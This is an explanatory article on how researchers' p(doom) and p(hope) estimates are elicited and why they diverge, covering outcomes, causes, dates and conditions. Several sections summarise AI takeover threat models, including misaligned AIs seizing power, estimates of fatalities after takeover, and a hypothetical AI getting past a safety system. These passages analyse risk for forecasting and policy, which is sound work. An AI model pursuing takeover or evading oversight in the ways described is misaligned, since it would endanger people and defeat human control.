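# Asking AI researchers for p(doom) and p(hope): how the questions are put and what the answers show

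## What p(doom) and p(hope) mean and where they came from

p(doom) is the probability that a person gives to artificial intelligence (AI) causing an existential catastrophe: human extinction, or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects. The p is ordinary mathematical notation for a probability. AI researchers, company heads, journalists and podcast hosts all trade these numbers, which run from zero to above 99%. A rarer and looser label, p(hope), stands for the probability of a good outcome. Neither label has a fixed question behind it, so two people who both answer "10%" may have different events in mind, over different periods, and on different assumptions about what gets built in the meantime.

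### Credences, conditions and averages

Every p(doom) is a credence, which is a person's degree of belief in a claim, stated as a probability from 0% to 100%. For example, someone who would take either side of a bet at three to one against rain tomorrow has a 25% credence that it will rain. The explainer *What is "p(doom)"?* notes that a speaker who gives 20% does not mean that doom has happened in 20% of similar cases.

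Cosmos Institute's *Not Even Wrong* opens with a probability calculated from records. In 1662 the merchant John Graunt used London's parish death records to work out that roughly 36 of every 100 children born in the city died before their sixth birthday. Anyone with the same records could repeat the calculation. A researcher's p(doom) instead describes how confident the researcher is, and there are no records to check it against. On this subjective reading, Cosmos Institute says, a person's credences only have to be consistent with each other, so someone who gives 20% to extinction by 2100 has to give 80% to survival until then, and at least 20% to extinction by 2200. This is slightly too lax, because most Bayesians (the statisticians and philosophers who work with credences) also require people to revise their numbers in a set way when evidence comes in. Researchers disagree, among other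 things, about how much evidence today's AI systems provide about extinction.

A conditional probability is the probability of one thing given another. Suppose a researcher gives 50% to someone building artificial general intelligence (AGI, meaning AI that matches or exceeds humans at nearly all intellectual work) this century, and 20% to catastrophe if someone does. If AI short of AGI poses no such risk, the overall figure is

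P(doom) = P(AGI) × P(doom given AGI) = 0.5 × 0.2 = 10%.

The same researcher can honestly answer "10%" or "20%", depending on which question she thinks she heard.

A survey's summary figure also depends on how the answers are combined. If five researchers say 1%, 2%, 5%, 10% and 82%, the median (the middle answer) is 5% and the mean (the sum divided by five) is 20%. The 82% answer accounts for most of the difference. Answers in real surveys are skewed in the same way. Cosmos Institute cites a mean of about 14% among AI researchers, while the median in the same survey was 5%.

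### How forecasters get their marks

Forecasters in other fields find out how well they did. *The problem with P(doom)* (Harford, 2026) describes the method of Philip Tetlock, who studies expert prediction. He ties the forecast to an objective measure, sets a deadline, and waits. The result is commonly scored with the Brier score, the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event occurred and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. A forecaster who gave rain an 80% chance scores (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 if it rains and (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64 if it stays dry. The score also gives forecasters a reason to be honest. Someone who believes the probability is c but announces r has an expected score of c(1 − r)² + (1 − c)r², which is lowest when r equals c.

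With enough forecasts, one can also check calibration, which is how closely the stated probabilities match how often the events happen. A superforecaster is someone with a record of unusually accurate forecasts in tournaments, on questions that have resolved. When a superforecaster gives a 17% chance to each of hundreds of different events, roughly 17% of them should happen. Calibration is a property of the whole record, so a single forecast of 17% can't be called calibrated or uncalibrated.

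Harford drily notes that "set a deadline and wait" is "not wholly satisfactory as a tactic" for judging forecasts of human extinction. If extinction happens, nobody will be left to score them. Survival poses a less obvious problem that matters more in practice, because it is the only result anyone will ever observe and it is weak evidence for choosing between low forecasts. Suppose one forecaster gives extinction by 2036 a 10% chance and another gives it 1%. If humanity is still here in 2036, the first will have given that result 90% and the second 99%, so an onlooker who began with no preference between them should now favour the second by only about 52 to 48. Telling the two apart reliably would take many repetitions, which extinction does not allow.

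Cosmos Institute argues that no outcome could show that a p(doom) of 30% was wrong. That is about right for 30%, but it is less true of very high estimates that come with a date. If someone gave extinction a 99% chance by 2036, human survival into 2037 would be strong evidence against that estimate.

A good record on other questions may not show that a forecaster is reliable on extinction by AI. Superforecasters earn their records on questions with short horizons and a history of similar events to draw on. Extinction by AI has no such history, and it is unclear which past events would count as similar. The philosopher Alan Hájek calls this the reference class problem and holds that it affects every account of probability. A forecaster might group AI extinction with new technologies that went wrong or with catastrophes that befell whole species, and would start from a different number in each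 case. For this reason, the computer scientists Kapoor and Narayanan (2026), in *AI existential risk probabilities are (still) too unreliable to inform policy*, want policymakers to understand that no validated model or method supports an extinction estimate. They still approve of quantitative forecasting in general, and Narayanan advises a large forecasting panel on AI.

Defenders of the practice reply that people who refuse to give a number still hold a belief about the odds. Eli Goldfine, a guest on the podcast Doom Debates, argued that without a reference class there is nothing to estimate from. The host, Liron Shapira, who puts his own p(doom) at 50%, answered that one could say that about anything and that nobody can opt out of having credences. He has a point, in that a person who decides whether to fund safety research is acting on some view of the odds. But stating that view as a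 percentage does not necessarily make it better informed, and Cosmos Institute observes that governments pay for pandemic preparedness without a headline probability for the next pandemic.

Harford describes a new project involving Tetlock, the Automatic AI Risks Outlook, that partly solves this problem. In it, AI systems forecast AI-caused disasters ranging from the loss of a billion pounds or a thousand lives to the loss of a tenth of the world's population. People can observe the smaller losses and score the forecasts of them. The forecast chance that AI kills around a billion people is under 0.5% by 2030 and under 5% by 2050. Nobody knows whether accuracy about thousands of deaths carries over to billions; Harford says only that we might learn something about the large losses from the small ones.

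### From a forum comment to the front pages

Tim Tyler, a programmer, usually gets credit for the term because of a May 2009 comment on LessWrong, a web forum of the rationalist community, whose members try to reason about all kinds of questions using probability theory. L'Express, citing a 2023 New York Times article, traces the term to a Boston programmer and adds that the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky later popularised it. Tyler's comment is the earliest known use, but that does not show that later speakers got the term from Tyler.

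Tyler asked why people had so consistently *over*estimated p(doom), and he suggested attention-seeking as one reason. The suspicion that people give high numbers to get attention therefore dates back to the term's origin. Unlike in current use, his "doom" did not refer specifically to AI. His examples were the astronomer Martin Rees, who had written of a probability of 0.5 in *Our Final Century*, and Al Gore.

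Interviewers began asking about AI risk without using the term p(doom). Gwern's *'x-risk' directory* lists a series of interviews on the subject that Alexander Kruel conducted between 2011 and 2013. For more than a decade, p(doom) remained shorthand among rationalists and a growing number of AI researchers, people who mostly knew one another's assumptions or could ask about them.

That changed in 2023. OpenAI released its language model GPT-4 in March. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, left Google and warned about the technology he had helped create. The heads of the three leading AI laboratories then signed a public statement on the risk of extinction. *AI #14*, an issue of a newsletter on AI, noted approvingly that CNN and The New York Times had covered the statement and that this time nobody at the White House laughed at the question. By July, ABC News' *AI’s dark in-joke*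 (2023) was reporting to Australians that AI experts were asking each other "What's your p(doom)?" In December, Business Insider's *What's your (p)doom?* (2023) listed the term as new slang, alongside "rizz", and explained it as a score out of 100, with high scorers called "doomers". The question also became small talk. Nicole Levin, who works at an AI startup, wrote in Calcalist that strangers at San Francisco house parties had asked her for her p(doom) many times.

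The second burst of attention came in September 2026, after Jacob Coxon resigned from the AI company Anthropic with a public warning and his colleague Evan Hubinger backed him with a p(doom) of over 10% within the decade. Coxon's post drew more than 110 million views, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment*, which described an online panic among people who had just learned that AI researchers routinely calculate the odds of human extinction. Explainers followed within days. In *Stop trusting the extinction math*, Shendruk (2026) defined the term and argued that the percentage made a wild claim seem scientific. The estimates had not changed much, but most of the people reading them were new and had never had the conversations in which the shorthand made sense.

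### p(hope), P(Bloom) and other names for the good outcome

p(hope) has no comparable history. It has no documented origin and no standard wording, and anyone who uses it has to explain what they mean each time.

The closest term to p(hope) in regular use is probably "P(Bloom)", which Shapira asks about on Doom Debates. In the Goldfine episode, "What's Your P(Doom)?" comes up about 41 minutes in, and "What's Your P(Bloom)?" has its own segment about 18 minutes later. Asking both suggests that a world can escape doom without blooming, because otherwise P(Bloom) would just be 100% minus P(Doom) and the second question would be redundant.

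The same word means something different on Doom or Bloom's *How will AI change our future?*, a website that places public figures on a line between two poles and invites visitors to find their own place. A position on this line is not a probability, because a person who gives extinction and paradise a 50% chance each and a person who is sure that the future will be middling could both end up in the centre.

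Philosophers have a more exact term, "existential eucatastrophe", though it is rarely used in conversation. It means an event as good as an existential catastrophe is bad, and Greaves, in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, credits Ord and Cotton-Barratt (2015) with suggesting it. This is a high standard, so a century much like the last one would involve neither.

The word "hope" is ambiguous in a way that "doom" is not, because in ordinary English it names an attitude. A patient can hope strongly for a recovery she thinks is only 5% likely. A researcher asked for a p(hope) might give the probability of a good future or a measure of how hopeful he feels, and the interviewer may never find out which. The interviewer also has to specify whether a future in which nobody builds AGI counts as good.

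### What the asker has to decide

In February 2026 Shapira put his usual p(doom) question to the streamer known as Destiny. Before answering, Destiny asked whether it meant the probability of general AI destroying the entire planet, and Shapira said it pretty much did. That roughly settled which outcome they were discussing, but an asker who wants a number that others can use has to specify more than the outcome.

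The "doom" in p(doom) can mean either human extinction or disempowerment, meaning a permanent loss of human control over the future, which people may survive. The post *Taboo P(doom)* points out that the two plausibly call for different interventions and that a sensible person would start from different odds for each. In the talk *Will AI end everything?*, the speaker separates them at the start and says she is mostly interested in the loss of the long-term future.

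Respondents may also have different causes of doom in mind. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) gives two broad paths, people turning very powerful AI into a weapon and people losing control of it, and a respondent may be counting only one of them. King (2024), in *Stop talking about p(doom)*, complains that many speakers use the term to cover nuclear war and climate change as well as AI.

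King also notes that the podcaster Lex Fridman apparently means the chance that AI *ever* kills everyone. That figure isn't comparable with one for the next ten years. Dates can also change when a forecast is repeated. Hubinger spoke in 2026 of the next decade, but a week later Shendruk reported that he had predicted destruction by 2030.

The part of a p(doom) estimate that speakers most often leave out is the condition, such as whether anyone builds AGI or what governments do about it. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum's copy of *Stop talking about p(doom)* observed that the figure might be far lower under effective global regulation than if nobody acts, yet people quote it as if it were a constant of physics. Commenters under *Yudkowsky on "Don't use p(doom)"* discuss a replacement that puts the condition first by asking what minimum policy would prevent extinction. One reader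 there asked whose policy, which suggests that the new question needs to be defined as carefully as the old one.

An answer also needs a clear scale. Shapira told Destiny that he could be off by a factor of ten, which would make an answer of 5% cover everything from 0.5% to 50%. The writer at Business Insider explained that p(doom) is a score out of 100, then gave her own as "maybe 0.05", which could mean one chance in 2,000 or one in 20. *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, from CSET, a policy institute at Georgetown University, proposes replacing the single probability with two quantities, belief and plausibility, which an official can get by asking two questions.

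A more precise question might be "What probability, in per cent, do you give to AI causing the death of every human by the end of 2100, assuming that someone builds AGI by 2050?" The asker still has to choose whom to ask. A safety researcher at an AI company, a professor of computer vision and a superforecaster know different things, and they may also have different incentives to answer high or low.

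## Defining the catastrophe: outcome, cause, date and conditions

In April 2023 Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who used to work at OpenAI, answered several versions of the p(doom) question in one post, "My views on 'doom'". He wrote it because people often asked him for the probability of a really bad outcome from AI, and because people had misread a few numbers he gave on a podcast. He puts the probability of an AI takeover at 22%, and the probability that most humans die within ten years of someone building powerful AI at 20%. By powerful AI he means AI that makes human labour obsolete. He puts the probability that humanity has "irreversibly messed up our future" within those ten years at 46%.

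These events overlap, so the three numbers can't simply be added. *Graphical Representations of Paul Christiano's Doom Model*, a forum post that collects diagrams of his list, also gives the parts he built it from. The 22% consists of 15% for a takeover by AI systems that humans build and 7% for a later takeover by smarter AI that those systems build in turn. The 20% consists of 11% for deaths in a takeover and 9% for deaths without one, for example in a more destructive war. The 46% is the 22% for takeover, plus that 9%, plus 15% for other ways of going permanently wrong while technology changes very fast, such as a lasting dystopia or people driving themselves crazy. Rearranged into pieces that don't overlap, his view looks like this:

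| What happens | Probability |
|---|---|
| AI takes over and most people die | 11% |
| AI takes over and most people survive | 11% |
| AI does not take over, but most people die | 9% |
| Neither, but humanity ruins its future in some other way | 15% |
| None of these | 54% |

Christiano's p(doom) could be 11%, 20%, 22% or 46%, depending on which event the asker has in mind, but lists of well-known people's estimates usually give only one number per person. Astral Codex Ten's *Why I Am Not (As Much Of) A Doomer (As Some People)* (2023), published six weeks before his post, put him at 10–20%. Within a week of the post, a newspaper headline put him at 50%. He could have held the same views throughout, since the two figures may refer to different events.

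### Outcome

Christiano's 20% is his probability that "most humans" die, not that humanity goes extinct. He explained in a comment that he meant more than half of humans, which could leave billions alive. Further down the list, though, he called his 9% for deaths without a takeover an "additional extinction probability", which he later conceded was imprecise. A commenter under *Yudkowsky on "Don't use p(doom)"* had met people with a p(doom) of about 45% who seemed to give 20% to extinction and 50% to takeover, but a casual listener would take the 45% as the chance that everyone dies.

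How much of the takeover risk is extinction risk? Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* offers a rough estimate, which starts from the assumption that misaligned AIs have already seized effectively all power. If they had no reason at all to keep humans alive, everyone would die, probably as a by-product of industrial expansion. But sparing humans would cost the AIs very little, probably less than a billionth of the resources they could eventually reach, so even a faint preference might be enough. The note gives about 70% to such a preference existing and sufficing. After some adjustments it arrives at a 15% chance of extinction through industrial expansion. It adds about 4% for AIs that actively want people dead and about 5% for killing in the course of the takeover itself, which makes roughly 25% in all. In the other 75% of cases around 35% of people die, so the expected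 share of humanity killed is

0.25 + 0.75 × 0.35 ≈ 51%,

which the note rounds to 50%. "Extinction" here means that every human is dead within 300 years of the takeover and because of it. "Death" includes an AI rewiring someone's brain without consent.

A reader who accepted most of this reasoning still gave no more than 10–15% to the AIs caring about humans even a little. By the note's logic, about 85% of takeovers would then end in extinction. Applied to Christiano's 22% for takeover, the note's figure gives about a 5.5% chance of extinction by that route, and the reader's gives about 19%. The note plays down the practical importance of such disagreements because a takeover would be terrible either way. That may be right for someone choosing what research to do, but a newspaper reader would understand the risk of extinction quite differently if told it was 19% rather than 5.5%.

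Disempowerment is harder to define than death, partly because it has to be permanent to count as an existential catastrophe. A commenter on the Christiano diagrams imagined a dictator whom AI keeps in power for a thousand years, after which things go well. Nobody would call that a good future, but it isn't irreversibly ruined either, so the respondent has to guess how to classify it. Several leaders in the field, surveyed in February 2026, also remarked that humans could lose control permanently without the future being bad.

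At the milder end, some forecasters ask about the death of a tenth of humanity (more than 800 million people). *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) calls a risk catastrophic when it affects roughly 10% of the world's population but allows eventual recovery, and existential when recovery is impossible. However, this threshold counts people affected, not just those killed, and the paper's examples include mass unemployment. A question that borrows the 10% figure therefore needs to specify whether it means deaths or other harms, such as job loss. The press rarely keeps such distinctions. In its report on the panic of September 2026, Axios referred to "human extinction" in one sentence and gave odds of 10%, 20% and higher for "AI catastrophe" in the next.

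### Cause

Someone who asks about extinction still needs to specify how AI must have caused it. Grey and Segerie sort the causes into misuse, where people deliberately do harm with AI; misalignment, where AI systems pursue goals that conflict with what humans want; and systemic risks, such as a concentration of power that no single actor intended. They add that many of the more than 1,600 risks in one published collection don't fit neatly into one category. For example, a government might steal an AI model, remove its safeguards to use it as a weapon, and then lose control of it. A respondent who has agreed to count only misalignment could reasonably include or exclude this case.

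Even careful authors leave this open. In his book *The Precipice*, the philosopher Toby Ord gives a chance of about one in ten that "unaligned artificial intelligence" causes an existential catastrophe in the next hundred years. *Some thoughts on Toby Ord's existential risk estimates* lists five things the phrase might cover:

- AI that isn't trying to do what its operators want
- AI that is trying, and makes a catastrophic mistake
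- AI that faithfully serves a malicious or power-hungry operator
- AI that serves what humanity believes it values, when its real values are different
- AI that does its job but destabilises something else, such as nuclear strategy

Ord writes mostly about an AI system seizing control, though he also mentions misuse and a gradual shift to an AI-controlled future. If his one-in-ten estimate covers only the seizure of control, and he thinks the other threats add to the risk, then his total for AI is higher than the commonly quoted figure.

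Limiting the question to one cause can lower the answer considerably. One writer on the Effective Altruism Forum defines p(doom) as misaligned AI killing or disempowering everyone and puts it at 2.6%, but gives another 8% or so to people using AI to cause extinction or permanent disempowerment. This writer's answer to a question about AI in general would therefore be about four times as high as their answer about misalignment. Restricting the question to takeover lowers Christiano's estimate from 20% to 11% for mass death and from 46% to 22% for a ruined future.

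The computer scientist Scott Aaronson's estimate in the Astral Codex Ten list was 2%. More recently he has given 5–50%, depending on the definition of doom, and he counts all kinds of scenarios in which humans doom themselves and AI plays a causal role. The numbers alone don't show how much of the rise comes from a change of mind and how much from a broader definition.

Wars can be hard to classify. Suppose two countries fight a nuclear war because one of them is about to build AGI and the other wants to stop it. No AI system has done anything wrong, but the war still counts under a broad rule that includes every catastrophe that would not have happened without AI. It doesn't count under a narrow rule that includes only harm AI systems cause against the wishes of the people running them. Either rule is workable as long as the person asking the question states it.

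### Date

Evan Hubinger's figure of over 10% is for the next decade, while many surveys ask about 2100. To compare them, people sometimes assume that the risk is the same every year. If the probability of catastrophe over *t* years is *p*, the probability over *T* years is then

1 − (1 − *p*)^(*T*/*t*).

If the risk is constant, a 10% risk over ten years is about 1.05% a year and leaves a 90% chance of avoiding catastrophe each decade. There are 7.4 decades from 2026 to 2100, so the chance of avoiding it throughout is 0.9^7.4 ≈ 46%, and the risk by 2100 is about 54%. Multiplying 10% by 7.4 would give 74%, which is too high because it counts the risk in later decades even when the catastrophe has already happened. By the same method, a 20% risk by 2100 is about 3% over the next ten years.

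The constant rate is reasonable for risks like asteroid strikes, which are about as likely in one decade as in the next. It is doubtful for AI, because most people who worry about extinction expect the danger to come with particular systems. Christiano thinks almost all the takeover risk falls within ten years of someone building powerful AI. Two forecasters could therefore agree on 10% for the coming decade and still disagree a great deal about the risk by 2100.

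- The early forecaster is sure that AGI will arrive within a few years. She gives 15% to the technology being deadly, and thinks that if it is, there is a two-thirds chance it kills everyone within the decade. That makes 10%. If humanity gets through the decade, she will conclude that the technology is probably safe. Her figure for 2100 can't be higher than 15%.
- The late forecaster gives only a 25% chance to AGI within ten years, and 40% to catastrophe soon after it arrives, which again makes 10%. He is certain that someone will build AGI by 2090, and he doesn't expect it to become any safer in the meantime. His figure for 2100 is about 40%.

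The formula gives 54% for both forecasters, but neither believes that figure. It doesn't account for what the early forecaster would learn by surviving, and for both it keeps adding risk after the dangerous period is over.

Ord's estimate is also hard to extend beyond the century it covers. *Critical Review of The Precipice* notes that he puts the total existential risk over the next century, from all causes, at one in six, and calls the present situation unprecedented and "unsustainable". Because he argues that this century is unusual, he would not treat its risk as a constant rate, which would imply about an 84% chance of catastrophe within ten centuries.

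Christiano's ten-year period starts when someone builds powerful AI, and nobody knows when that will be. If it happens in 2045, his 20% covers the period to 2055. Anyone who wants his probability for 2050 has to combine it with a forecast of when powerful AI will arrive. Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, told Shapira in 2025 that his p(doom) was about 12% and that he gave at least 9% to extinction by 2050. Extinction within 25 years therefore makes up at least three quarters of Buterin's p(doom), whereas less than half of Christiano's 46% involves the death of most people. Christiano's p(doom) is nearly four times as high as Buterin's, but their probabilities that people alive today will be killed are much closer.

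A question with no date covers the whole future of the species. If the yearly risk is constant and above zero, the probability that AI will *ever* cause a catastrophe is 100%.

### Conditions on what someone builds

If a researcher thinks there is a 50% chance that someone will build AGI by 2100, and a 40% chance of catastrophe if they do, her unconditional probability of catastrophe is 0.5 × 0.4 = 20%. If she also thinks there is a 2% chance of catastrophe without AGI, she has to add 0.5 × 0.02 = 1%, which makes 21%.

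She may have another number for superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human. Suppose she thinks AGI would lead to superintelligence 80% of the time, and that all the danger comes from superintelligence. Her 40% given AGI then implies 50% given superintelligence, because 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4. Her unconditional number will rise when AI progress speeds up. If she raises her probability of AGI from 50% to 90%, her p(doom) goes from 20% to 36%, even though she hasn't changed her mind about what AGI would do.

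People who compile lists of p(doom) estimates often leave out the conditions attached to them. Geoffrey Irving, who has worked on AI safety at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the UK's AI Security Institute, gives 50% if someone creates superintelligence. Holden Karnofsky, who used to run the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, sometimes appears in lists at 10–90%. The range comes from a 2022 essay in which he imagined that someone develops very powerful AI soon. He wrote that he had little sympathy for anyone who put the odds of takeover in that scenario below 10% or above 90%, so the range covers the opinions he found reasonable under that condition. Astral Codex Ten listed him at 50% but warned that this was for "a somewhat related question".

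### How Bengio got to 20%

Yoshua Bengio, who shared the Turing Award for his work on neural networks, told ABC News in July 2023 that he had arrived at about a 20% probability that AI "turns out catastrophic". According to the report, his inputs included a 50% chance that AI reaches human-level capabilities within a decade, and a greater than 50% chance that AI or humans would then turn the technology against humanity at scale. Multiplying these gives more than 25%, so his estimate must have included at least one more step that lowered it.

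A plausible candidate is the chance that humanity defends itself. Bengio, in *FAQ on Catastrophic AI Risks*, proposes a poll of experts on four statements. A is that within ten years we will know how to build a superhuman AI system at a cost that a midsize company can afford. B is that, given A, someone will deliberately instruct such an AI to do something catastrophic. C is that, given A, someone will instruct it in a way that makes it autonomous and dangerously misaligned. D is that existing defences will protect us even so. The risk is then

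P(A) × [1 − (1 − P(B)) × (1 − P(C))] × (1 − P(D)).

The middle bracket is the chance that at least one of B and C happens. With 50% for A, 30% each for B and C, and 20% for D, the formula gives 0.5 × 0.51 × 0.8 ≈ 20%. These inputs are made up to match the interview, and Bengio may have reached his number differently.

The formula simplifies by treating B and C as independent once A is true. A society careless enough to let someone order a catastrophe is probably also careless about misalignment, and if the two tend to happen together, the chance of at least one is lower than the bracket gives. Bengio also wants to average the final product over many experts' answers, which is better than averaging each input first. Suppose one expert gives 90% to AGI and 90% to disaster given AGI, and another gives 10% to each. Averaging the inputs first gives 50% times 50%, or 25%, while averaging the experts'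 products, 81% and 1%, gives 41%.

Bengio defines catastrophe broadly. He counts severe damage to human rights and democracy as well as the deaths of a large fraction of humanity, and he includes both misuse (B) and misalignment (C) as causes. His 20% is therefore a very different forecast from someone else's 20% for extinction by misaligned AI.

All four of Bengio's statements begin by "assuming no structural and relevant regulatory change in our society". He says that cutting the number of users with access to such systems by a factor of 1,000 would reduce the risk by almost as much. This is true if the combined risk from all users is small to begin with. But if 10,000 organisations each had a one in 1,000 chance of causing a catastrophe, a catastrophe would be almost certain, and cutting their number to ten would reduce the risk to about 1%, a hundredfold improvement. Even so, policy could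 change a p(doom) estimate more than most disagreements about the technology do.

### Forecasts that already count on governments

In September 2026 the engineer known as 15, who founded the website 15.ai, put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at less than 1%, explaining that he expects humanity will always find ways to intervene. His forecast is at least as much about people as about AI. It doesn't support the argument that nobody needs to intervene, because the low number depends on people intervening.

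Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 90% chance that governments act effectively, a 2% chance of catastrophe if they do, and a 50% chance if they don't. Her overall figure is

0.9 × 0.02 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 6.8%.

A minister who reads "7%" and decides that the risk is too small to regulate has moved the country towards the 50% case. The minister needs to know the gap between 2% and 50%. A reader of the political writer Richard Hanania made this point in a comment, saying that some optimistic forecasters surely expect governments to ban or curb the technology, so one can't go from "forecasters aren't too worried" to "we shouldn't regulate". Other forecasters give low numbers because they think AI isn't dangerous, and their view is an argument against costly regulation, so the minister also needs to know why a forecaster's number is low.

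Christiano's figures show how much this can matter. His 15% for a takeover by AI systems that humans build assumes realistic efforts to prevent one. He would say about 50% with no effort at all, and perhaps 80–90% if that continued indefinitely. He warns that "no effort" isn't very clear, because companies want their products to work and would do some of the safety work anyway. Another commenter gave over 95% to disaster if the response is inadequate, and said that nearly all of his uncertainty was about whether society would respond well enough. Ord's one in six for all existential risks also assumes that humanity takes the problem seriously, and he thinks the risk would be about twice as high under business as usual.

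High numbers have the same ambiguity. *AI Experts on Catastrophe Scenarios*, a page on If Anyone Builds It, the website for Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book, calls the single probability defeatist because it lumps together people who think the world can't prevent catastrophe and people who think it can but won't. The page favors giving several probabilities, each for a different response. The post on Yudkowsky's complaint asks for at least two: the risk if someone builds superintelligence soon, under present conditions and with present techniques, and the overall risk. A commenter objected that nobody will build superintelligence with present techniques, and that people would quote the first number as if it were the second. These objections seem a good reason to state the condition carefully in the question, but a weak reason to go back to a single number.

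The wording of a condition can mislead respondents. Ord, writing about climate change, distinguishes two ways an estimate of risk can fall: people cut emissions, which lowers the risk, or scientists learn that the climate is less sensitive than they feared, which lowers only the estimate. A question that begins "If governments do nothing about AI..." can confuse the two. A respondent may reason that governments would do nothing only if AI had turned out to be harmless, and so give a *lower* number than for a world with strict rules. The asker can avoid this by specifying that governments do nothing even if AI looks dangerous.

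A question that fixes the outcome, the cause, the date and the conditions might run:

> "Assume that someone builds AGI by the end of 2040, and that governments add no new rules on AI to those in force today, however dangerous AI looks. What probability, in per cent, do you give to all humans dying by the end of 2050 because AI systems acted against the intentions of the people running them? Leave out deaths from wars between humans or from people deliberately using AI to kill."

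The asker can then repeat the question, replacing the condition about rules with "governments respond as you expect them to". If the answer falls from 30% to 10%, the respondent thinks the expected response removes two thirds of the risk.

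## Defining the good outcome: good AGI is not the same as no AGI

A researcher who puts p(doom) at 10% gives 90% to all other outcomes. These include futures in which AGI cures diseases and ends poverty, futures in which nobody builds AGI, and futures in which people survive AGI but wish it had never come. Subtracting p(doom) from 100% therefore gives only the probability of avoiding catastrophe. To get p(hope), the asker has to separate the good AGI futures from the rest of that 90%.

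One way to separate good AGI from no AGI is to ask for the probabilities of four possibilities that don't overlap and together add to 100%: no AGI by the chosen date, or AGI with a good, mixed or catastrophic outcome. "Mixed" means anything between good and catastrophic, such as a richer world in which most people have less freedom.

### Two people who both say 10%

Suppose Anna and Ben each have a p(doom) of 10%, and an interviewer asks them for the other numbers too.

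| | Anna | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| No AGI by the date | 80% | 5% |
| AGI, good outcome | 10% | 75% |
| AGI, mixed outcome | 0% | 10% |
| AGI, catastrophe | 10% | 10% |

Anna and Ben both give 90% to "not doom", but Anna gives AGI only a 20% chance of arriving, while Ben gives it 95%. Their risk of catastrophe given AGI is therefore 10/20, or 50%, for Anna and 10/95, or about 10.5%, for Ben. Ben also gives good AGI 75%, against Anna's 10%. If they learned only that a company had built AGI, Anna's p(doom) should jump to 50%, while Ben's would hardly move.

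Anna resembles a guest whom Shapira interviewed in *Justin Helps (@Primer on YouTube) is Worried about AI Takeover*. Helps, a science educator, puts his p(doom) at 5% by 2040 and 70% by 2100. Shapira splits the question into whether AI *can* kill us and whether, if it can, it *will*, and Helps gave about 95% to "will". Dividing his p(doom) figures by 95% implies that he gives AI about a 5% chance of being able to kill everyone by 2040 and about a 74% chance by 2100. His 95% chance of avoiding doom by 2040 therefore comes almost entirely from futures in which AI is still too weak to kill everyone. Futures in which AI could kill everyone but doesn't account for about a quarter of a percentage point.

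Changing the date moves probability between the rows. Scott Alexander, in Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions*, gives a 25% chance of AGI by 2027, 50% by 2034 and 75% by 2045, where AGI means AI that could do 90% of knowledge-work jobs. His "no AGI" row is therefore 75% for 2027 and 25% for 2045. He also gives only a 50% chance that AI will be doing half of those jobs within ten years of becoming able to do them. AGI built in 2044 may have changed very little by 2045, so the asker needs one date for building AGI and a later one for judging the outcome.

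The "no AGI" row can also include catastrophes, such as a nuclear war in 2040 or a plague that terrorists design using an AI weaker than AGI. Anyone who wants p(doom) to cover the plague has to give it a separate row.

The "no AGI" category can also contain very good futures. *Five Worlds of AI*, by the computer scientists Aaronson and Barak, describes one called "Futurama", in which AI does many experts' tasks at a small fraction of the cost and reduces poverty but remains a tool. A respondent with a demanding definition of AGI would count this as "no AGI", even though another respondent may mean exactly this by good AGI.

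### AGI that nobody can build and AGI that people decide not to build

A researcher might give a high probability to "no AGI" because she thinks the science is too hard, or because she expects governments to ban it. The philosophers Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, in *AI Survival Stories*, separate these two reasons. They list four ways in which humanity might survive the next few thousand years:

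- technical plateau: scientific barriers stop AI from becoming extremely powerful
- cultural plateau: humanity bans the research
- alignment: extremely powerful AI exists, but its goals give it no reason to destroy humanity
- oversight: some of that AI would destroy humanity, but people detect and disable it in time

"Extremely powerful" means powerful enough to threaten humanity's survival. The paper treats the four as layers of protection, each of which matters only if the earlier ones have failed. P(doom) is then the chance that all four fail. If each has a 50% chance of working when needed, p(doom) is 0.5⁴ = 6.25%.

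They try out the method on several imaginary forecasters, such as an "alignment fan" who has the most faith in alignment and the least in a technical plateau. The same inputs also give the rest of the partition:

| Forecaster | Science too hard | Ban | Powerful AI, humanity survives | Humanity destroyed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong optimist | 90% | 9% | 0.99% | 0.01% |
| Moderate optimist | 50% | 25% | 18.75% | 6.25% |
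| Alignment fan | 10% | 18% | 50.4% | 21.6% |
| Cultural plateau fan | 5% | 28.5% | 18.6% | 47.9% |
| Pessimist | 10% | 9% | 15.4% | 65.6% |

The strong optimist has by far the lowest p(doom) but sees less than a 1% chance that people will live alongside powerful AI. The alignment fan's p(doom) is about 2,000 times as high, but the alignment fan gives that future a 50% chance. A patient waiting for a cure that only powerful AI could find should hope that the alignment fan is right.

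The philosopher Kate Vredenburgh says in a reply that starting from destruction and asking what could save humanity makes it easier to divide up the possibilities. She may well be right, but the number of layers affects the answer. Someone who gives each of four layers a 50% chance of failing gets a p(doom) of 6.25%. Leaving out one layer would double that to 12.5%, and adding a fifth would halve it to about 3.1%.

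The two kinds of plateau require different things of people alive now. If AI stops advancing because the science is too hard, Cappelen and colleagues say, safety researchers can concentrate on ordinary harms such as accidents and misinformation. A ban requires governments to agree that AI is extremely dangerous and then to hold back even though each could gain by going ahead. Cappelen and colleagues think an accident might bring this about. They imagine a safety system that stops an AI from destroying a small city in 2030. Nobody is alarmed enough to ban anything, and ten years later a stronger AI gets past the safety system and destroys humanity. They conclude only that preventing an accident can remove the motive for a ban, not that people should let accidents happen.

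A ban can also end, whereas a real scientific barrier would remain. If governments are still enforcing a ban in 2050, it may only have delayed the danger until 2060. Not every ban would lead to a good future either, since the authors note that leaders might impose one to entrench their own authority.

Some cases fit neither reason. AI might be possible but too expensive to be worth using for most jobs, which is one way Aaronson and Barak think it could "fizzle". They compare this future with nuclear power, which many would say fell short of its potential more for political than for technical reasons. AGI might also arrive late. A respondent in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), a survey of AI experts, complained that "the current approach does not lead to general AI at all!" Someone who holds that view can still expect AGI by another method.

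### Is a future without AGI a good one?

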